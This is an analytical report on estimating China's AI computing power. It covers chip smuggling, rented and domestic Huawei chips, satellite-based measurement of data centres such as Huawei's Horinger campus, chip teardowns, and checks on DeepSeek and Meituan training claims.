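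Zakaria doubts that Chinese labs can use rented chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that Chinese limits on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle than distance. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which also counts against Zakaria's view. A training run needs fast links between chips in the same building, but how far away the engineers are matters little.

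A country can lose access to rented chips more easily than to chips it owns. Miller's *The chip war’s next battleground* reports that the US government restricted China's access to overseas data centres in November 2026, so ChinaTalk's April figure for rented chips may be out of date.

### From allegations to an estimate of smuggling

For 2024, ChinaTalk took its smuggling figure from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their median was about 140,000 chips, and Zakaria counted each as one H100 equivalent (H100e). The 2025 figure came from a simulation. Its median was 240,000 H100e until American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips worth about $2.5 billion. The case raised the median by 30%, to 312,000.

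Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published later that April, makes the most detailed estimate. It lists every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 and converts the chips to H100e, for a total of about 282,000. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e. Another 111,000 comes from press reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported 50,000 chips that Nvidia didn't find at the company's sites.

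The researchers then lowered the total because some allegations are false or exaggerated, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Since journalists and prosecutors miss many cases, they then raised the estimate by dividing it by an assumed detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that has come to light.

A simplified version of the calculation uses the middle of each range. The researchers assume that between half and all of the Supermicro chips went to China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. The midpoints are about 106,000 and 56,000 H100e, and the smaller cases add 30,000, for 192,000 in all. The researchers also assume that reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves roughly 153,000. The rest depends on the detection rate:

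| Assumed detection rate | Chips smuggled by the end of 2025, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of this side gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The table covers almost the same range by changing only the detection rate, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from that rate, which nobody has measured. The researchers chose a median of about 25% by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which they put detection at 25% and 33%. Using one analogy instead of the other changes the estimate by about 150,000 H100e. Their range for the rate is also unclear, since the main text gives 10% to 80% and a note gives 10% to 60%.

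The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters from The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and the researchers used a range of 38 to 150. For sales per vendor, they followed CNAS and used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives about 118,000 chips for 2024, while the high ends would give 1.8 million. Some buyers arrange their own supply, so the researchers assumed that about 82% of chips pass through vendors, which raises the midpoint total to about 144,000. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

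Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the court cases, and obtained a median of 660,000 with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the 700,000 estimate than the weights would suggest because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from them pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which would be fully justified only if the two methods' errors were unrelated. But both methods rely on much of the same journalism, and five cases appear in both lists.

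Customs records also give some support to the evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the difference would correspond to about 180,000 H100e. But such gaps can also arise without smuggling. Importing countries commonly record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they send them, so a server made in Malaysia and shipped through Hong Kong can appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's.

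Epoch AI's median estimate is 46% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from the number of chips, which Epoch AI puts at 466,000 and ChinaTalk at 378,000. The rest comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell generation. Using Epoch AI's figure in ChinaTalk's table would raise the total from 2.8 to about 3.1 million H100e, which is well within ChinaTalk's interval.

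### How many chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, rejected that number. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, put shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025.

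The two sides may partly have been counting different things. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in breach of export controls. Each 910C chip needs two. SemiAnalysis counts every finished chip, including those built with Taiwanese dies, whereas an official interested in what Chinese factories can do might leave those out. SemiAnalysis's definition is the right one for counting the chips China has. Epoch AI also estimates 800,000 for 2025, but it takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the match is weak confirmation.

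The forecasts for 2026 diverged again. Patel and colleagues expected production to fall because Huawei was running out of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues thought China's own memory makers could supply only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 more in 2026.

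Epoch AI instead puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000 H100e:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, more ordinary memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining stockpile, and stacks smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The two groups nearly agree on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues considered the slower kind but judged it unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. Huawei still designed a chip around it for the stage of inference in which a model reads a prompt, where slow memory does less harm. The total also matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans, though a plan isn't proof of deliveries. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei alone adds nearly as much in 2026 as ChinaTalk's whole domestic line, which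 covers all earlier production.

### Counting the work instead of the chips

Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk estimated the total from how much computing China's AI services need. Corvino first estimated that serving every user would take 237,000 H100e running continuously.

The largest piece of that, about 50,000, is business use. Corvino began with an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At those minimum values, they used

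200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion = 290 trillion tokens.

An H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour in this model, so the work takes about 360 million chip-hours a year, or 41,000 chips running constantly. Corvino then added an estimate for other American providers, based partly on what the article calls a "vibe", and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much. He added another 75,000 H100e for recommendation systems, surveillance, and military and industrial uses, for which there is almost no public evidence. The 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e.

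Chips that serve users are not busy all the time, because demand drops at night and operators keep some in reserve for peaks. Corvino assumes that they work 55% of the time:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e.

Training needs a separate calculation. Corvino takes DeepSeek V3's published 2.788 million chip-hours, multiplies by 1.5 for likely under-reporting, and scales up to 20 labs and state bodies with their failed runs and experiments. The result is 298 million chip-hours a year, over 100 times the V3 run. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so

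298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e.

Together these make about 558,000 H100e, the fewest chips that could do the work. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are operating at a given moment, because others are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between jobs:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

That last assumption affects the total more than all the estimates of chatbots and cameras. At 10% the total is 5.6 million, and at 30% it is 1.9 million. Corvino considers the whole range plausible. Also varying the 55% figure between 40% and 70% widens the range to 1.6 to 7.2 million.

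### Do the two totals confirm each other?

Zakaria and Corvino shared their estimates only after finishing them, so neither adjusted a total to match the other's. The agreement between their totals is still weaker evidence than it looks. They took it as a sign that they might be on the right track, but warned that both could be wrong.

Corvino could have chosen any rate from 10% to 30%. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance of coming within 10% of Zakaria's total is about one in five. Corvino took the 20% rate from conversations and from what others commonly propose. Some of those people may have derived their rate by comparing workloads with existing chip counts, in which case the two methods are not fully independent.

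The calculation also seems to allow for idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle for eight months of the year. Corvino's 20%, however, is the share of all purchased chips that are doing anything at a given moment. To use it consistently, the analyst should divide only the chips at work. These are the 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, 34,000 for training:

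(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e.

That is half the published figure. The 20% probably doesn't mean the share of chips in service, although that reading could justify the published figure. It would mean that four-fifths of China's chips are in boxes, in transit or in reserve, which is hard to believe when the country's labs delay releases for lack of chips.

The totals also may not cover the same chips. Zakaria's 2.8 million includes about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. Corvino's final step covers only chips that China has purchased, but some of the work in the first step must run on rented ones. If the demand estimate describes only chips inside China, it should match Zakaria's other three lines, which add up to 1.8 million. The two figures match at a rate of 31%, just above the top of Corvino's range.

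Recent growth puts the method under more strain. The official token counts suggest that daily use in mid-2026 was almost nine times the 2025 average. With nine times the inference and the same utilisation rates, Corvino's formula gives

(9 × 431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 20 million H100e,

which is as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. China can't have that many chips. It must be using its chips much harder than in 2025, or getting more tokens out of each, or both. Anyone who updates the demand estimate therefore has to update the utilisation rates too, and no public source measures them well.

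The official total of about 1.6 million H100e is a more useful check on the estimate of 1.8 million inside China. It comes from a separate source and doesn't depend on a utilisation rate, though officials may have added up inflated chip ratings.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

All these totals measure only peak 8-bit speed. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses 16-bit speed instead. This measure is easy to apply because manufacturers publish the speeds, but two countries with equal totals can have very unequal AI capabilities.

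Memory causes the largest distortion for China. To produce each token, a chip reads a large part of the model from memory but does fairly little arithmetic with it, so memory speed often limits how fast it can work. Nvidia's H20 has weak arithmetic but fast memory, and ChinaTalk thinks it may serve users better than an H100 despite its low rating in H100e. If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, China's legal imports would come to 1.7 million units of inference capacity, almost four times the 463,000 in the table. Huawei also looks less weak when compared on memory speed. Counting only the chips Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times larger in operations per second but 71 times larger in memory speed.

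Networking puts China at a disadvantage because its chips are weaker. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results, so a country that needs more chips to make up for weaker ones also needs more exchanges. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries that each have computing power equivalent to 2 million H100 chips. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest kind, in a handful of data centres. The other has about 7 million, including only 50,000 of the newest kind, scattered over several sites. ChinaTalk concludes that the second country could not train the next generation of frontier models at all. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with a stock somewhat like the second country's. Huawei already links 384 chips in one high-speed system, compared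 with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI considers networking Huawei's most competitive area, but says Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well its largest systems perform.

The same article also shows how easily specialists confuse one chip rating with another. It gives a B200's speed as about 10 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which would make the chip count as 5 H100e, but ChinaTalk used a factor of 2.5, which it attributed to Epoch AI, for its count.

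Software determines how much of a chip's peak speed users get. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. On the same Nvidia system, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. It would therefore be reasonable to lower estimates of the Huawei chips' computing power to account for their software, but no public test shows by how much.

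*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes a separate unit for inference, based on an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent with a long context. The estimate accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 is worth eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than it has in 8-bit operations, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the results. The world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of the Blackwell chips behind that growth went to buyers outside China, so China's share of agent capacity is probably lower than its share of H100e. The unit does not account for the maturity of software, and in a test with Kimi K3 the GB300 achieved only about half the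 predicted throughput.

An analyst can deal with these problems by reporting more than one number. For training, the most useful addition is the number of recent chips a lab has in one place, and for serving users it is total memory speed. H100e is still a reasonable unit for a first comparison, especially when the gap is as wide as the one between the United States and China.

### Totals published since April

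Epoch AI has published several figures for China's share, and they are easy to mistake for disagreements.

| Source | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 6 April 2026 | Just over 5% of the world | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 14% of the world | All four lines |
| King, May 2026 | Less than 5% of the American figure | Chips that China is projected to own in 2026 |
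| Epoch AI, October 2026 | About 10% of the world | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including those made there |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to nearly 1.2 million H100e, or 6% of the world's 20 million, so the first two rows are consistent. The two rows also share most of their data. On 30 April Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership figures, so China's share on the same web page before that date isn't comparable with its share afterward. Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had corrected an error that inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, which is more than ChinaTalk's total for domestic chips.

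The October figure, announced in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is the most useful newer one because it is based on customs records. It tracks where chips went and excludes what Chinese firms rent abroad, so it is comparable to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China, or 9% of the world's total. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports the same data and adds that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but under 10% of their computing power. The American share of new computing power rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026.

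The October share also gives a rough number of chips. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it reached about 32 million by mid-2026, and a tenth of that is about 3 million in China. That would be well above ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, though for a date at least several months later.

An official who licenses exports can compare a proposed sale with either figure. King reports that American licences cap H200 sales at 75,000 chips per Chinese customer. An H200 counts as one H100e, so ten customers buying the maximum would add 750,000 H100e, which is 42% of ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million, or 25% of 3 million.

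## Checking claims about data centres, chips and training runs

Nobody can check a national total of H100e directly, because so much of it depends on guesses about smuggled and rented chips. Claims about one data centre, one kind of chip or one training run are easier to test, because all three leave evidence that their owners can't easily hide, such as the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof.

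### Measuring Huawei's Horinger campus

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Most AI data centres keep the equipment that removes this heat outdoors, so an analyst can count the cooling units in satellite images and estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China.

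The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In satellite images, the buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone probably didn't hold them, which left four buildings that could.

| Step | Result | Basis |
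|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment on four buildings | 286 MW of IT power | Type, number and size of the cooling units |
| Share of racks in use | 216 MW | A reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the district |
| Buildings already running | 170 MW | Signs of operation at three of the four |
| Chips | About 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs | Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened |
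| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 0.76 H100e for each 910C |

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. To estimate it, the researchers multiply the number of cooling units by the capacity of each, then subtract a little because lights and power supplies also give off heat. To estimate the number of chips, they divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. At Horinger, that figure is about 1.5 kW per chip. Cunningham (2026) gives a similar figure in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, with 16,000 Ascend chips needing about 23 MW, or 1.4 kW each.

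Small details in satellite images suggest that three buildings are running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different instant and the blades move in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also mentions cars parked in front of one building. For the fourth building, a local government announced in September that the completion paperwork was done, and Epoch AI allows three more months for installing the servers.

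The 286 MW estimate is uncertain because, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the same cooling unit can remove up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or half as much, depending on how the owner runs it. Actual errors have been smaller. For seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, close to the roughly 212 MW that the industry's usual conversion gives for the water flow listed in a permit (144,480 gallons a minute). But the analyst has to identify the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

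Horinger has no such permit to check the power estimate against, but it has other visible equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI estimated the electrical substation at 304 MW and the backup generators at 230 MW. Both figures are close enough to 286 MW that a large error in the power estimate is unlikely. The 76% occupancy rate is less well supported, because it describes the whole district rather than Huawei's buildings.

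### Power per chip, and the 7% figure

Dividing Horinger's power by its compute gives

170,000 kW ÷ 81,000 H100e ≈ 2.1 kW per H100e.

The American site that Cottier and Bye chose for comparison is Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e, so there the figure is

946,000 kW ÷ 1,112,000 H100e ≈ 0.85 kW per H100e.

Horinger therefore needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same peak speed. Xataka attributes the same ratio to SemiAnalysis, but this agreement is only limited support. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at Horinger from the site's power, using an assumed efficiency for Huawei's chips, so the ratio mostly reflects that assumption. The Colossus figure is better evidence because SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing gives chip numbers for each phase, 440,000 in all, and Epoch AI used the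 cooling equipment to check that the last phase was finished.

Horinger's 81,000 H100e are about 7% of Colossus 2's total. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power and 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt. With Nvidia's newest chips, Horinger's 170 MW would supply about 200,000 H100e, which is still only 18% of Colossus 2's total, so most of the gap comes from the difference in power. Xataka concludes that China is short of chips and not of electricity. That may well be right, since Huawei could have built a larger campus if it had more chips, but the images don't show why the campus is the size it is.

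The 7% is also a rough estimate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also lists a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1,475,000 H100e, which would lower the share to 5.5%. And Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another campus in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100e, or 11% of the lower Colossus figure. None of these percentages compares the two countries, because each country has many other sites.

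Horinger's listed cost of $6.4 billion adds no evidence beyond the estimate of its IT power, because Epoch AI calculates the cost by multiplying that power by $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever the country or hardware. About $12 billion of that rate is for construction, which may be much cheaper in China. *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* (Tom's Hardware) reports that SemiAnalysis put the cost of a new Chinese campus, Galaxy, at a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects. If that ratio applied to construction at Horinger, the total would fall to about $4.8 billion.

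### What a satellite can't see

An image can't show which chips are inside a building, and a wrong guess about them can change the result more than any error in the power estimate. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). Epoch AI had previously assumed that the site held only Ascend 910Cs, but now assumes a mixture that includes older 910Bs and 84,000 of Nvidia's H20s, each of which adds little to the H100e total. Six days later, Cottier and Bye still named Wuhu as a site likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

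The user of a data centre is often uncertain too. Epoch AI first listed VNET, the company that built the Bayin Ulanqab campus, as the owner of the chips there, then changed the owner to "ByteDance (speculative)" in late October. The names of Colossus 2's users come from the companies' own announcements.

Images also don't show how hard the chips are working. Epoch AI notes that AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that a site's chips may not all be used for one training run. A moving fan shows that something inside is hot, but the heat could come from a fake cluster or from servers running chatbots.

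A site visit can answer some of these questions. SemiAnalysis's researchers visited Galaxy in September and saw one 5 MW hall operating. They put the first phase at 120 MW, and Epoch AI lists 118 MW. Epoch AI's figure would be good confirmation if it reached that figure independently.

### Taking chips apart

Huawei doesn't always disclose who makes its chips, but a laboratory can often find out. Engineers open the package, strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer under an electron microscope. They then compare the size and arrangement of the chip's smallest features with those of chips whose maker they know.

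In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without describing its processor. The Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart for Bloomberg and concluded that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. (Smaller numbers mean denser and generally faster chips.) The United States was using export controls to try to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometres, and many people in Washington had thought that such a phone was years away. TechInsights had provided some warning a year earlier, when it found SMIC's 7-nanometre work in a small bitcoin-mining chip.

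One phone can't show how many such processors a factory can make, or at what cost. In September 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said that she had no evidence that China could make them at scale, and the teardown did not provide any. Whether China could do so depended partly on yield, the share of a factory's chips that work. A laboratory can't measure yield from a chip that has already been tested and sold. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres was below 50%, against 90% for TSMC.

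Teardowns of Huawei's AI chips had nearly the opposite result. TSMC had made a batch of dies, officially for a Chinese company called Sophgo. Blablová and Rahman explain that reverse engineering showed the dies matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities. In October 2025 TechInsights reported that samples of the newer 910C also contained TSMC dies, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

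A few samples prove that foreign parts reached Huawei, but not what share of its chips contain them. The estimates of 2 to 3 million Taiwanese dies come from other supply-chain evidence. Given these findings, an analyst can assume only that a "Chinese chip" is Chinese-designed. A lab that trains a model on Ascend chips may be using silicon and memory that China can't yet make in the same quantity.

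### DeepSeek V3 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek's report on its V3 model supplies enough numbers for outsiders to test one against the others. The model's size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The disclosed 2.788 million GPU-hours are about 1.0 × 10¹⁰ seconds of work by one chip. On average, then, each chip performed

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.0 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

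DeepSeek's H800s have the same peak speed as an H100, about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. DeepSeek's implied utilisation, the share of peak speed that went into useful work, is therefore 33% measured against the 16-bit peak or 17% against the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so a fair figure lies between the two. Meta reported 38–43% in 16 bits for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so DeepSeek's claim does not require extraordinary efficiency.

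If DeepSeek had claimed fewer than about 460,000 hours, the claim would have been impossible, because the chips would have had to exceed their maximum speed. The arithmetic shows that the 2.788 million hours it disclosed would have been enough, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used more. If it had used twice as many, the implied utilisation would have been half as high, and many badly run clusters do no better than that.

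The famous cost is one further multiplication. DeepSeek assumed that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Many journalists and investors nevertheless took it as the cost of building the model when DeepSeek's R1 became famous in January 2025, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. They were comparing the cost of renting chips for one successful training run with the price of buildings and chips that would be used for years.

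Developing V3 certainly cost more than $5.6 million. Cunningham thinks a final training run may use one-fifth or less of the computing in a development programme. At that ratio, the computing for V3 would have cost at least $28 million at the same rental price, excluding salaries. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that their servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. SemiAnalysis counted about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. If the rest were H20s, all 50,000 chips together had only about 24,500 H100e of computing power.

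SemiAnalysis's figure is also an estimate, and DeepSeek hasn't published its own. The two figures are compatible, because a company can own $1.6 billion of servers and complete one training run that would cost $5.6 million in rent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) gives a cost of less than $300,000 for R1, but this covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

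### Models said to be trained on Chinese chips

By 2026 the argument had moved from what Chinese labs spend to whose chips they use. The grades in the table depend on who vouches for each claim. A claim is "confirmed" if people other than the claimant could see the result, and "plausible" if its numbers are consistent but no outsider has checked them. An "unsupported" claim might still be true.

| Claim | Grade | Why |
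|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips can run leading Chinese models | Confirmed | A cloud company has served DeepSeek's R1 from Huawei chips since early 2025 |
| Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 domestic accelerators | Plausible | The computing and memory figures fit, but all come from Meituan |
| A Huawei-led team did post-training of DeepSeek V4-Pro on Ascend chips | Plausible | A modest job, announced by a city government |
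| Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips | Plausible for the main run; "entirely" is unsupported | No chip-hours to test |
| Z.ai has filled a 1 GW data centre with Chinese chips | Unsupported | It would need about half of a whole generation of Huawei chips |
| DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips | Unsupported | Neither Huawei's statement nor the leaked transcript establishes it |

Much of the confusion comes from the word "training", which covers two stages. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens and thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Post-training improves the model with selected examples and practice tasks. Much of that work involves running the model many times on separate groups of chips, which is easier than pre-training to do on weaker hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei and several Shenzhen institutes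 completed full post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The claim came from the Shenzhen government through the South China Morning Post and, even if accurate, covers only post-training.

Blablová and Rahman trace the first claim of wholly domestic training to January 2024, when iFlytek reportedly trained its Spark 3.5 model that way. They also examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware, so any claim of domestic training from those years deserved some doubt. By late 2025 there were more cases, though several were partial. Baidu continued the pre-training of a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, according to Hugging Face, while Ant Group trained on clusters that mixed Chinese chips with Nvidia's.

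Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a stronger model than any of these. Tom's Hardware describes it as "purportedly trained entirely" on Huawei's Ascend chips. To test the claim, an outsider would need to know how many chips were used and for how many hours, as for V3. "Entirely" would also have to cover the experiments before the main run and any other models that generated training data, either of which might have run on Nvidia chips.

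The same article relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. The Horinger figures provide a rough test. If 1 GW is the power for the whole facility, Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling would leave about 714 MW for computing. At 1.5 kW each, that is about 480,000 chips, more than half of the estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold to all its customers by the end of March 2026. Z.ai could have bought newer chips as well, but a partly filled site is much more likely. Images of the cooling equipment would show how much of the gigawatt is ready for use.

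### Meituan's 50,000 accelerators

Meituan, best known for delivering food, announced in 2026 that it had trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, and Meituan put the training data at more than 35 trillion tokens. The V3 formula gives

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations,

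about three times V3's total. Someone who used all 1.6 trillion parameters would get a figure 33 times too high and might wrongly dismiss the claim as impossible.

Meituan didn't name the chip, but it said that each one had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB, and that memory was the main bottleneck. That rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 GB, and the newer 950 series. It fits the Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB. The admission also makes the account more credible, because a company inventing a success would have little reason to include it.

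Cunningham's central estimate for such chips is 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 34 days on 50,000 of them. At the 910B peak speed given by Blablová and Rahman, this implies average utilisation of 18%, a little over half of V3's. Cunningham reaches this by assuming that the chips made progress about 60% of the time and ran at 30% of their peak speed while training. The 30% comes from a Huawei run on about 6,000 chips. A cluster eight times larger would probably have more failures. If only 40% of the time had been productive, the run would have taken about 52 days.

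DeepSeek disclosed its chip-hours, so an outsider could calculate the utilisation and judge whether it was believable. Meituan hasn't disclosed how long its run took, so an analyst has to assume the utilisation and calculate the duration. Almost any claim would pass this test, because there is no disclosed duration to compare the result with.

Other checks don't rule out the claim. Huawei had sold about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs by March 2026, so Meituan would have needed roughly 8% of them. At 400 watts per chip plus the usual overhead, the cluster would draw about 35 MW, which is small enough for analysts of satellite images to miss. Outside benchmarks put LongCat near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a competent model well below the frontier. That result is believable for a run of this size. Meituan also says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but nobody outside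 the company can check this.

If the chips were 910Bs, many of their dies may have come from TSMC. The run would still be good evidence that Chinese engineers can make 50,000 Huawei chips work together, which matters a great deal for export controls, but much weaker evidence that Chinese factories could supply another 50,000.

### The DeepSeek leak

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered questions from investors in a private meeting, and a transcript soon circulated online. According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips.

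The best evidence that the leak is real is DeepSeek's reaction. Bloomberg reported on 25 July that the company had paused a planned second round of fundraising, and that Liang was frustrated that confidential discussions had become public. If the transcript were forged, the company would more likely have denied it. The report supports the meeting and the leak, but it doesn't confirm every sentence of the text. Somebody could have added lines to a genuine transcript, and copying errors are common. Chinese speakers usually count large numbers in units of 10,000, so 16,000 is "1.6 *wan*", and losing the decimal point would turn it into "16 *wan*", or 160,000.

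An analyst should look for the earliest copy and compare it with later ones, since an inserted passage may be missing from some versions. Confirmation from someone who attended would help, especially if that person hadn't read the transcript first. A detail that was secret in July and later proved correct would also help. Technical accuracy is weaker evidence, because a well-informed forger could also describe the hardware correctly.

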